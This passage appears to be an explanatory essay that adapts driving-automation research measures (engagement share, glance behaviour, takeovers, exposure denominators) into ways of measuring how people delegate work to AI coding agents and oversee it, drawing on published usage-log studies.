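# Applying the measures of naturalistic driving studies to people who delegate work to AI agents

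## What driving studies record, and what an agent session is

A naturalistic driving study uses cameras and sensors in the car to record people's ordinary driving over weeks or months, with no experimenter present and no assigned task. Traffic researchers have used the method for about twenty years to see what drivers do in the seconds before a crash, which police reports and drivers' memories capture poorly. More recently they have applied it to cars with partial automation (Level 2), which steer and control their own speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and step in when needed.

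People who use AI agents are in a somewhat similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that acts by using tools, for example to edit files, run commands or send messages. A person asks for something and the agent does the work, but the person still answers for the result and can take the work back. A study of agent use can ask how much people hand over, whether they watch, and when they step in. Driving researchers have spent years finding ways to measure these things for cars.

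### How the recording works

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid for one such study of partial automation. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute lent ten cars to 120 drivers from the Washington, DC area. Each driver used one for four weeks in place of their own car. The fleet had two each of five models, from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. Drivers got about an hour and a half of instruction and setup, with roughly the explanation a dealer would give, and then drove wherever they normally would. They could earn up to $500, depending on miles driven and questionnaires completed, but they earned nothing extra for using the automation.

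Cameras filmed the road ahead, the driver's face, the hands and lap, the footwell, the view behind and the instrument cluster. A microphone recorded sound, and the recorder also logged speed, braking, lane position and location. Earlier work that Russell and colleagues cite suggests that drivers get used to the cameras in under an hour.

The result is far more video than anyone can watch, so the team sampled it. Software flagged hard braking, lane departures and sharp turns, and trained staff checked the video to see whether a crash or near-crash had really happened. They also drew a baseline sample, meaning ordinary moments to compare with the dangerous ones. For each driver they picked up to twelve random moments with both steering and speed automation on, up to twelve with only one of the two on, and up to twelve with neither on although both were available. Each moment came with the ten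 seconds before it and the five seconds after. Staff went through these 15-second clips noting where the driver's eyes and hands were and what else the driver was doing. They worked shifts of six hours at most, because people who watch for rare signals get worse at it as time passes, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. (It is also one of the main worries about drivers who supervise automation.)

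Researchers take four kinds of measurement from a record like this. The engagement share is the proportion of driving during which the automation is acting. Glance measures cover how often, and for how long, the driver's eyes leave the road. A takeover is the return of control to the driver, either because the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off, or because the system disengages itself. An exposure denominator is the quantity, such as miles or hours, used to convert a count of events into a rate. A count of near-crashes means little without one, since people who drive more will have more of them.

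### How much the car did, and per what

Over four weeks, the 120 drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed automation on, an engagement share of 32.5%. But in four of the five models the steering automation did not normally work below about 40 miles an hour, and leaving out the slower miles raises the share to 43%. Measuring by time instead of distance would lower the share, because slow miles take longer. If the slow miles averaged 20 miles an hour and the fast ones 60 (invented but plausible figures), the automation was on for only about 22% of the driving time. The 43% is closest to how often drivers used the automation when it was available, and the 22% is closest to how much of their driving time it was on.

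Drivers were also selective about when to use automation. Russell and colleagues found the odds of having it on were about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as on business or industrial roads, and about half as high in rain as in clear weather.

This makes crash rates easy to misread. The team identified 71 crashes and near-crashes. The rate was 0.18 per 1,000 miles with both features active (13 events) and about 0.40 in all other driving. Nearly all of that gap comes from slow driving, where people hit curbs and misjudge parking spaces, so it doesn't show that automation halved the danger. Below 40 miles an hour with no automation on, the rate was 0.75. Above 40, it was 0.16 with neither feature on and 0.22 with one, and the team's statistical model found no difference between the conditions. With between 7 and 13 events in each group, the model was unlikely to detect any but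 a large difference.

The study recorded only five crashes, all minor. In the only crash counted as having both features active, the driver tried to enter a buses-only lane, pressed the brake, which switched the automation off, and then hit the gate at low speed. The team counted it as a crash "with automation" because the features were on at some point in the clip, but a rule with a different time window could have excluded it.

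### Where drivers look

The studies disagree about attention. Russell and colleagues found drivers doing something besides driving in 65.4% of clips with no automation on, 61.9% with one feature on and 59.5% with both. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0506). During these side tasks, drivers had their eyes off the road 13.2% of the time with both features on and 11.7% with neither, which was also not a significant difference. The team concluded that side tasks were unrelated to use of the automation.

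Those percentages are high partly because a 15-second clip has more room for a side task than a shorter one does. When the team cut the window to six seconds, the overall figure dropped from 62% to 53%, about what an earlier study had found with six-second windows. The side-task label was also broad. The most common task was interacting with a passenger, and the next was adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the automation properly also has to do.

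*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at MIT and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examines 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, in non-urgent highway driving. Drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on than without it, and they made fewer driving-related glances off the road. The most frequent and longest off-road glances went down or to the center of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds.

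Drivers also seem to disengage more as they spend more time with a system. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed ten volunteers in a Volvo that could center itself in its lane. The longer the volunteers used that feature, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, compared with driving manually. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a month the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

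The ratio of 17 should be treated with some caution. It comes from only ten drivers, and it is probably so large because hardly anyone drove hands-free in the first days. It is also a corrected figure. Hand-coded video gives rich data, but the results depend on accurate coding, and after publication IIHS found errors in how staff had coded the Volvo footage. It recoded all of that footage and left out a second group of ten drivers, in Range Rovers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks.

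IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports similar results from a larger trial. The 29 Volvo drivers, in three groups with different software versions, all ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. In the third group, the share of time drivers spent distracted while using the automation stayed above 30% throughout the month.

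A companion study put 14 people who were new to partial automation into Teslas, which at the time monitored attention only by sensing slight turns of the wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, counted 3,858 attention reminders in a little over 12,000 miles of Autopilot driving. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Video showed the drivers looking away more and nudging the wheel in time to quiet the alert, so the drop in escalated warnings did not mean they were becoming more careful.

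The study that found no effect had many more drivers than any of the others, which counts in its favor. But its drivers had passed a check of their driving records, and Russell and colleagues themselves say that these drivers were probably safer than average. The drivers also had only four weeks with unfamiliar cars. The same objection applies to the MIT and IIHS trials, most of which also lasted a month. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation* describes a newer project and notes that earlier research mostly used the first versions of these systems, in some cases with drivers who barely knew the vehicle.

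In the most recent analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) conclude that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when partial automation is on. On balance, it seems likely that drivers look away more, that the increase varies a good deal with the car and the driver, and that a short study can miss it.

### Why long glances carry weight

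Five minor crashes in 216,585 miles are too few to compare crash rates directly. Researchers therefore rely on behavior that earlier work linked to crashes, and the best-known example is glances. The link between glances and crashes comes from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving in a metropolitan area over 18 months.

Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, examined crashes and near-crashes in which the recorded driver was at fault. For each one, they added up how long the driver's eyes were off the road ahead, from five seconds before the trouble started to one second after. They did the same for 5,000 ordinary six-second stretches of driving and compared the two sets to get an odds ratio.

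As a made-up example, suppose the driver looked away for more than two seconds in 20 of 100 dangerous events and never looked away in the other 80. In a baseline of 1,000 ordinary stretches, suppose the driver looked away that long in 100 and never looked away in the other 900. The odds of a long look away are 20/80 in the events and 100/900 in the baseline, and their ratio is 2.25. For a rare outcome such as a crash, this means roughly that looking away for that long goes with a bit more than twice the risk.

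The measured ratio for looking away for more than two seconds in total was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.78). For totals of two seconds or less, the ratios ranged from 0.82 to 1.31 and none differed reliably from 1, so short looks away showed no clear added risk. Leaving out glances at mirrors and side windows, which are part of driving well, raised the ratio for longer totals slightly, to 2.27.

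Klauer and colleagues measured the total time drivers looked away from the road within six seconds, so three quick looks at a phone could add up to more than two seconds. People often quote the result as a rule about any single glance longer than that. The result also rests mostly on near-crashes, which the team pooled with crashes because the two looked nearly identical in the vehicle data. The size of the effect depends on the choice of baseline. A later reanalysis of the 100-Car data, published by NHTSA, used a different comparison and found a smaller but still clear effect, with an odds ratio of 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) for two seconds or more.

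Time spent looking away is a useful measure in driving because the danger is in front of the car and can appear within a second or two, so a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss it.

### Who ends the automation, and what happens next

Most takeovers happen for ordinary reasons, such as an approaching exit or the driver wanting to steer. The MIT paper *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) drew on about 97 hours of driving by two people with Autopilot, and found that even small turns of the wheel and small changes of speed ended the automation. The number of driver-started takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how often the car was about to do something wrong.

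When the system disengages itself, the driver may have no choice about the timing. For *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 14 drivers a Cadillac with the hands-free system Super Cruise for a month each. Over 5,514 miles with the system engaged, it disengaged itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles, mostly in daylight and on dry roads.

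Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel about 1.5 seconds after the system disengaged. Their glances took longer to recover. The share of glances going to the road fell from 80% to 69%, while the share going to the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had just happened. Glances began returning to their normal pattern after about 6.1 seconds, and even then drivers were looking at the road less than before the disengagement. The 6.1 seconds comes from a statistical method that finds the point at which the drivers' pooled glance pattern shifts, so it is a poor guide to how fast any one driver recovered.

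Hands on the wheel are a weak sign that a driver knows what is going on. Russell and colleagues recorded 449 requests to intervene, alerts that ask the driver to take hold of the wheel, and in 331 of them the driver already had a hand on it. In the other 118 cases, the driver reacted within five seconds 95 times, after 0.94 seconds on average, and put a hand back on the wheel 83 times, after 1.79 seconds on average. These averages make the drivers look quicker than they were because they leave out the 23 cases with no visible reaction. The team closely reviewed six of the slow or missing responses and found drivers who were watching the road and seemed to be testing how long they could keep their hands off the wheel.

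### A session with a coding agent

An invented but ordinary example introduces the vocabulary for agents. A software developer notices that invoices dated on the last day of a month show up under the next month. At 10:00 she asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent searches for the code that handles invoice dates, opens two files and changes a line in one of them. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the agent has made four so far.

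A minute and a half in, the agent is ready to run the program's tests. Every session has a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Hers allows the agent to read and edit files but not to run commands, so a permission prompt appears on her screen, where she can approve or refuse the command. She is writing an email in another window. Four minutes later she notices the prompt and approves the command for the rest of the session. One test fails. The agent edits the second file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. At 10:08 it stops and writes a short summary of its changes.

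The period from 10:00 to 10:08 is one turn with seven tool calls. A turn runs from when the agent starts on a request until it finishes, asks the person a question, or is stopped. A permission prompt only pauses the turn. In this turn, the agent worked for about half of the eight minutes and waited for her during the rest. It matters whether one counts the working time or the waiting time, much as the choice between miles and minutes mattered in the driving studies.

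The developer then reviews the lines that the agent added and removed. She reads the change in the first file carefully, skims the change in the second and accepts both. A mistake in the second file that none of the tests cover would be a silent defect, an error in the output that the available checks do not reveal.

Next she asks for an extra test to cover leap years, and this time she watches. The agent starts renaming a function that a colleague's program also uses, and she presses stop. Stopping an agent in the middle of a turn is called an interruption. It is the closest equivalent here to a driver's takeover, and it is one kind of override, which is any human act that stops, refuses, corrects or undoes what an agent did. Refusing the earlier prompt would also have been an override, and so would undoing the edit the next morning. She tells the agent to leave the name alone, and a third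 turn runs to the end. The three turns make up one session.

She could also have approved the test command in advance, sent the first request and gone to lunch. People call this asynchronous delegation, meaning that the agent works while the person does something else, and the person reviews the work later. Drivers using partial automation are not allowed to do the equivalent.

The software can log nearly all of this with timestamps, including each request, tool call and prompt, the four-minute gap and the moment she pressed stop. This log corresponds to the brake and steering data recorded in a study car, but it has no counterpart to the car's cameras. The log would look the same if she had spent those four minutes reading the command closely before she approved it.

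## Four driving measures redefined for agent sessions

Engagement share, glances, takeovers and exposure denominators are fairly easy to compute for a study car because there is one car, its automation is either on or off, and the trip ends when the driver gets out. Agents can run side by side and keep working after the person has gone home, so the same measure can have several defensible values for one working day.

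In a hypothetical example, a developer works from 9:00 to 17:00 (480 minutes). Agent A runs from 10:00 to 13:00 (180 minutes) and agent B from 10:30 to 12:30 (120 minutes). Agent C runs from 22:00 to 2:00 (240 minutes), while the developer sleeps. During the day, she spends a total of 45 minutes watching A or B.

### Engagement share

For agents, the closest equivalent to the share of driving with automation on is:

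*Engagement share = minutes of working time with at least one agent acting ÷ minutes of working time*

A and B together cover the three hours from 10:00 to 13:00, so the share is 180 of 480 minutes, or 37.5%. B adds nothing to the total because A was already running. A share computed from clock time this way cannot exceed 100%.

Adding up running times gives a different answer. A and B total 300 agent-minutes, or 62.5% of the working day, and including C brings the total to 540, or 112.5%. The 62.5% is better read as an average of 0.625 agents running at any given moment of her working day. The 112.5% can't be read that way, because C ran outside the 480 working minutes in the denominator. It is clearer to report C's time separately, as 240 agent-minutes outside working time.

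Usage studies do publish summed figures. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) add up the running time of all the turns a person starts on a given day, so one person's total for a day can exceed 24 hours. By that rule, all of C's minutes count toward the day it started, although half of them came after midnight. They measure parallel work separately, by counting turns in different threads that overlap for at least 30 seconds.

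To compute either version, a researcher needs the start and end time of every turn and a rule for counting waiting time. In the invoice session described earlier, the agent spent four of its eight minutes waiting for the developer to approve a command. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes, which would make that turn eight minutes long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, leaves out of session time any period of more than two minutes in which neither the person nor the agent does anything. That rule would make the turn about four minutes long. A long limit makes sense if the agent is running a slow test suite, and a short one if it is waiting for a person. Recording when each permission prompt appears and when the person answers it would show which gaps were spent waiting for a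 person.

Some agents also start their own helpers, called sub-agents, and these need timestamps too. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that sub-agents don't always run at the same time, and that many Codex runs never had several going at once. Four sub-agents working five minutes each total 20 agent-minutes either way, but they take 20 minutes of clock time in sequence and five in parallel.

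The denominator is harder to get than the numerator. A car's recorder can run for the whole trip, but an agent's log has no entry for the hour the developer spent in a meeting. Baumann and colleagues warn that their time measures miss the coding people do before and after a session. The 480 minutes have to come from another source, such as a calendar, a diary or a record of computer activity.

Time is also a weaker measure of work for agents than for driving. Automation covers a mile at about the speed its driver would, but a more capable model can finish the same work sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study based partly on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, notes this effect. If A and B ran twice as fast and still overlapped, the developer's engagement share would fall from 37.5% to 18.75%, although she had delegated the same amount of work.

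Estimating the size of the work would avoid this problem. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, used a language model to estimate how long each task in 5,305 transcripts would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared those estimates with the time people actually spent. Such estimates are probably the closest equivalent to miles driven for agent sessions, but they are rough. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across seven staff members, and the paper treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

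### Attended share

A driver's attention has to be on the road while the car is moving. A person can attend to an agent's work while it happens or afterwards, so attended share needs two versions. The version for watching is:

*Watched share = minutes spent watching a running agent ÷ minutes that agents run*

The developer watched for 45 minutes. That is 25% of the 180 daytime clock minutes when at least one agent was running, 15% of the 300 daytime agent-minutes, and 8.3% of all 540 agent-minutes. The 25% figure best measures her daytime habits, and the 8.3% figure best measures how much of the agents' activity anyone watched.

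Her 8.3% is also out of a possible 33.3%, because watching one agent at a time from 10:00 to 13:00 without a break would have covered only 180 of the 540 agent-minutes. A low figure can therefore come from running many agents as easily as from neglecting one, and how many agents a person can supervise well is a separate question.

The version for finished work is:

*Reviewed share = amount of output a person examines ÷ amount of output the agents produce*

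Suppose A and B together change 300 lines of code and C changes another 300. The developer reads 60 of A and B's lines before she goes home and all of C's the next morning, so her reviewed share is 360/600, or 60%. A and B have a watched share of 15% and a reviewed share of 20%, while C has a watched share of zero and a reviewed share of 100%. Judged by watched share alone, C would look like the most neglected agent, even though she checked its work most thoroughly.

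Lines are a convenient unit for code, and pages or spreadsheet cells might suit other work. When the agent's output is an action, such as a booking or a sent message, the unit has to be the action.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which describes an interface for overseeing coding agents, also separates real-time monitoring from review after the fact. Following earlier research, it adds setting limits and planning the work together, two forms of oversight that happen before the agent starts. Neither version of attended share includes these, so a developer who spends half an hour on a careful plan and then goes for a walk while the agent works has a watched share of zero.

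Measuring the watched share requires something like the cameras in a study car. A log of which window is in front helps, but the person may be looking at a phone, so a screen recording combined with eye tracking is better. Coders then need a list of what counts as watching. Russell and colleagues had to make the same decision for cars. They coded mirrors and side windows as "on road" and the instrument panel as "off road", even though the panel displays the state of the car's automation. Researchers studying agents have to decide whether reading the agent's running commentary counts as watching, or only looking at its commands and edits.

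The share of an agent's work that people keep, which version histories already record, is not a reliable measure of the share they reviewed, because developers can keep code they never read. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much agent-written code survives into a commit, meaning a saved version of the project. They found that a higher share survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, and point out that this might reflect better output or less scrutiny.

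Total minutes also don't show how attention is spread out. The developer's 45 minutes could be one sitting or thirty checks of 90 seconds each. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes recording the number of context switches, the length of uninterrupted stretches of work and the time a person takes to refocus after a switch. The main harm from constant checking may be to the developer's own work.

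The share of work that people review can be enough for one agent and too low for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Override rate

An override rate is a count of overrides divided by some measure of exposure. Most of the difficulty is in the count, because people override agents in several ways and each leaves a different trace:

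| What the person does | Where the trace is |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent in the middle of a turn (an interruption) | Time of the stop, in the log |
| Refuses a tool call at a permission prompt | Decision and its source, in the log |
| Tells the agent that it got something wrong | Text of the next message |
| Tells the agent to undo or abandon its work | Text of the next message |
| Reports that the result doesn't work | Text of the next message |
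| Deletes or rewrites the output by hand | Later versions of the file |

The result depends heavily on which events are counted. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, people interrupted 4.5% of turns, but the figure rises to about 50% when corrections, rejections and failure reports are also counted.

Even with the same list, researchers can sort the same message differently. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction if the person supplies missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, has labeling instructions that exclude information the agent could not have had. If a developer writes, "The tax rates changed last week, use these instead," the message is an override under the first rule and ordinary conversation under the second. The *SWE-WhatIf* rule fits the definition of an override better,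 since the agent did nothing that needed correcting, but a coder who applies it has to judge what the agent could have known. Coders also have to use judgment when they apply another of the paper's instructions, which counts a question as a correction if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made.

An override count should include only refusals made by the user. Claude Code can export records of its activity, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation lists two possible decisions for a tool call (accept and reject) and six possible sources for the decision. The sources "config" and "hook" stand for settings and automated scripts, and the other four stand for choices the user made. If a standing rule blocks a command, the log contains a rejection although nobody looked at the command. Rejections by the user have the source "user_reject" or "user_abort".

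An override, like a driver's takeover, doesn't always mean the automation made a mistake. Anthropic found that people also interrupt because the agent is slow, or because they already have what they need and want to take the next step themselves. These interruptions still count as overrides, but researchers who use overrides as evidence of errors need to record the reason for each one.

One mistake can also produce several overrides. In the invoice session, the developer's stop and her message about the function name could count as an interruption plus a correction, or as a single event. Baumann and colleagues avoid double counting by looking for pushback only in messages that are not interruptions. Grouping overrides by the agent action that prompted them would be more thorough. It would also assign late overrides to the right turn, so if she complained on Tuesday about an edit from Monday,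 the override would count toward Monday's turn.

### Exposure denominators

The driving studies could calculate rates per mile or per hour. Rates for agent sessions have at least five possible denominators, and the choice can change which person overrides more often. In the following invented week, Developer 1 interrupts agents six times and Developer 2 four times.

| Interruptions divided by | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Higher rate |
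|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6 in 60 (10 per 100) | 4 in 20 (20 per 100) | Developer 2 |
| Tool calls | 6 in 900 (0.67 per 100) | 4 in 1,000 (0.40 per 100) | Developer 1 |
| Agent-minutes | 6 in 300 (2.0 per 100) | 4 in 500 (0.8 per 100) | Developer 1 |
| Tasks | 6 in 12 (50 per 100) | 4 in 5 (80 per 100) | Developer 2 |
| Consequential actions | 6 in 30 (20 per 100) | 4 in 8 (50 per 100) | Developer 2 |

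Developer 2 interrupts the agent two-thirds as many times as Developer 1, so his interruption rate is higher than hers when his exposure is less than two-thirds of hers, and lower when it is more. He has a third as many turns but slightly more tool calls, because his turns average 50 calls and hers average 15. His rate is therefore higher than hers per turn but lower per tool call.

Interruptions per turn is a true proportion, because an interruption ends the turn and so each turn can have at most one. But a turn can last twenty seconds or an hour. Tool calls vary less in size, though their number depends on how the agent divides its work, since one agent can change ten files with a single command while another edits them one by one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a typical session as having about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt,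 so one interruption in such a session is about 25% of turns but about 2.5% of tool calls.

Agent-minutes account for long turns but shrink when models get faster. Tasks are closest to what people care about, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Consequential actions are hard to reverse or affect other people, such as deleting data or emailing a customer. They matter most for harm, but a person or a model has to classify them, and they are rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API appear to be irreversible.

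Sessions are a poor denominator because they have no fixed length. *Wink* (2026) tests a system that corrects coding agents when they misbehave. It reports 4.2% fewer engineer interventions per session as a sign that the agent needed less human oversight. But the agent's running time per session fell by 4.3%, a change that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that engineers intervened about as often per minute of agent time as before.

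*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests, as a general principle, measuring the hazard per opportunity for events that become more likely with repeated exposure. For human overrides, what counts as an opportunity depends on the type of override. A person can refuse a tool call only at a permission prompt, so the refusal rate should be the number of refusals divided by the number of prompts. If someone lets the agent run without asking, there are no prompts, and the rate is undefined rather than zero. A study therefore has to record the permission mode along with the refusals.

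A person can interrupt an agent only when she is around to do it. Suppose the developer from the worked day interrupted three times, always while watching. Her rate is 0.56 interruptions per 100 agent-minutes over the full 540, 1.0 per 100 over the daytime 300, and 6.7 per 100 watched minutes. If she started a second overnight agent, the first rate would drop even though she did nothing different at her desk. For harm, the overnight minutes belong in the denominator, because an agent can delete a file at 1:00 as easily as at noon.

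How a study picks its sample also matters. Russell and colleagues chose not to adjust their sample of clips for how much each person used the automation, because they wanted to draw conclusions about drivers. Anthropic drew its public-interface sample from individual tool calls, and acknowledges that this gives extra weight to uses that involve many calls, such as software engineering. Its sample is good for describing what agents use their calls for, but less so for describing the people and companies using them.

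### Where the driving assumptions fail

The driving definitions assume one vehicle, one driver, one road and someone or something in control at every moment. Agent work can break each of these assumptions, which affects some measures more than others.

When a person uses several agents at once, the clock-time engagement share still works. The summed version is no longer a share, but it remains useful as an average number of agents. The watched share works for each agent separately, but a pooled figure needs to be reported with its ceiling. An agent can change with a software update or a new permission mode, whereas a lent car stays much the same for a month. Russell and colleagues documented how each car's automation behaved before they lent it out. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes something similar for agents, which is to score the code that runs an agent, without executing it, for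 its impact and for the oversight it allows. Such a score can describe the agent, but none of the four measures can be computed from it, because they all depend on what a person does.

In Russell and colleagues' study, drivers agreed that nobody else would drive the car, but more than one person is often responsible for an agent's work. A colleague may review a change before it goes live, and Anthropic notes that such later review can be invisible in its data. In that case, the reviewed share computed from one developer's screen will be too low. The measure still works if the researcher follows each piece of output and checks whether anyone examined it. The same applies to overrides, since a colleague who rejects the change has also overridden the agent. Engagement share doesn't need this adjustment, because it describes one person's working time.

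"Eyes on the road" depends on there being a single place to look, where danger will become visible in time. A person working with agents may have three windows to watch, and the error may be in a file that none of them shows. Researchers can still measure how much the person looks at the windows, but the two-second threshold for glances has no obvious meaning.

The assumption of continuous control matters most for takeovers. In a car, the driver takes over steering or braking when the automation stops. When an agent finishes or stops, often nobody is working on the task until the person comes back. A refused tool call may not hand over anything either, since the agent can simply try another way. (Russell and colleagues thought "taking over" was the wrong term even for their own drivers, who had been supervising all along.)

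Response time therefore means something different in agent sessions. Russell and colleagues separated a driver's reaction, such as a glance at the instrument panel or a hand starting to move, from the intervention, when a hand was back on the wheel. An agent's log records only the equivalent of the intervention, the click on "approve" or "refuse". To measure the reaction, a researcher would need to know when the person first noticed the prompt. Because the agent normally waits for an answer, a slow response to a prompt mostly delays the work. But delay is dangerous when the agent is already doing something harmful and the person has to interrupt it.

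Of the four measures, the override rate transfers best to agent sessions, because counting overrides does not require the person to be in continuous control. A developer who restores a file the morning after an agent edited it has still overridden the agent. She can override an email to a customer only before the agent sends it.

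## How long agents act and how many run at once, from usage logs

Three groups have published figures on how long agents run, based on agent software logs. Anthropic reported on Claude Code in February 2026 and OpenAI on Codex in June. The latest version of SWE-chat, from a team at Stanford, covers data up to September. All three could time the agents' work closely, but none recorded the rest of the person's working day.

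### Whose sessions the logs contain

Anthropic's February study drew on Claude Code sessions and on requests that other companies' agents send to Anthropic's models through its public API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish and time each turn. It cannot reliably tell which API requests belong together. The 998,481 individual tool calls it sampled from that traffic give some idea of what agents do, but not of how long they run. All the running times therefore come from interactive use of Claude Code, mostly for software engineering.

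Johnston and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, compare people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own employees. Nearly all the employees use Codex every week. They have no usage limits and get a lot of help from colleagues, and the paper presents them as a preview of what heavy use might look like elsewhere. Among the other active users of ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% of those on business plans and fewer than 1% of those on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Not every Codex turn involves an agent acting. In one week in June, only 60.3% of turns used any external tool.

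The Stanford dataset, SWE-chat, comes from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire, which saves a transcript of each session next to the code in a public repository. The September version that Baumann and colleagues describe has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April. About 69% of sessions are from Claude Code. Early adopters of a new tool are probably unusual developers, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session never reaches the dataset, so SWE-chat probably underrepresents long unsuccessful turns. Other researchers can open the sessions and recompute the figures, whereas the two companies published only aggregates.

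*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller dataset that helps to check the others. It contains the logs that Claude Code and Codex save by default on the user's computer, covering 4,265 sessions by 43 developers over about eight months of the team's own daily work.

### Length of a turn

In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly steady. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat. (The same post also gives a figure of about 42 minutes, presumably from after the fall.)

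| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns covered | Interactive Claude Code use | Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat | Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers |
| Median | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 90th percentile | – | Under 1.5 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 99th percentile | – | – | 43.9 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes | – |

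The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users may have come to trust the tool with more, or given it harder tasks. The fall may have come from the doubling of users between January and mid-February, and from people switching from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays. Anthropic offers these as hypotheses, and its data can't separate them.

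The 55 minutes in SWE-chat is weak evidence that turns kept getting longer after January. Anthropic's figure is a seven-day average near its highest point, while the SWE-chat figure pools eight months. If Claude Code's share of the 229,000 prompts in SWE-chat matches its share of the sessions, the top thousandth is only about 160 turns, or four or five a week. With so few turns, the weekly figure would vary a lot, and Baumann and colleagues find a steady median and a fluctuating tail.

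The biggest difference is at the 90th percentile, which is more than four times as high for Zhu and colleagues' developers as in SWE-chat. Slow commands are a likely reason. In the TraceLab logs, tool calls lasting over a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, and people who build and test computer systems for research probably run more of these slow calls than most developers do.

Most of the running time may be in long turns, even though the median turn is short. Turns in TraceLab lasted 4.3 minutes on average, almost seven times the median. Half of them took 38 seconds or less and the next 40% took at most 6.4 minutes, so together these contribute at most 2.9 minutes to the mean. The longest tenth must contribute at least the other 1.4 minutes, which is a third of all running time, and it probably contributes a good deal more. Russell and colleagues sampled random moments of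 driving, and the equivalent for studying agent sessions closely would be to sample random minutes of running time. Random turns would mostly be so short that the person hardly had time to look away.

Turn length is also a poor guide to the size of the job. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of personal accounts. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over roughly the same months, the median length of a Claude Code turn in SWE-chat hardly changed. The two datasets cover different products and users, but the contrast fits the idea that faster models can handle larger requests without running for much longer.

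All of these figures leave out much of the work that people hand over and walk away from. In its June 2026 report on Claude Code, Anthropic calls the non-interactive use it excluded "a substantial share of activity". *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest data on such work, covering 635,886 runs of GitHub's cloud agents on public repositories up to late September 2026. A developer assigns a task, and the agent works on GitHub's machines and submits the result for review. Each run corresponds to one turn. Runs averaged 45.6 tool calls, compared with about 9 per prompt in SWE-chat and 11 in TraceLab. The paper gives no running times, and some of the extra calls are overhead, because the agent starts each run in a fresh environment. Still, making four to five times as many calls suggests that turns are considerably longer when nobody is waiting.

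A failed automated check, rather than a person, started 1.9% of these runs. As an extreme example of duration, Anthropic describes a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Hours of running time per day

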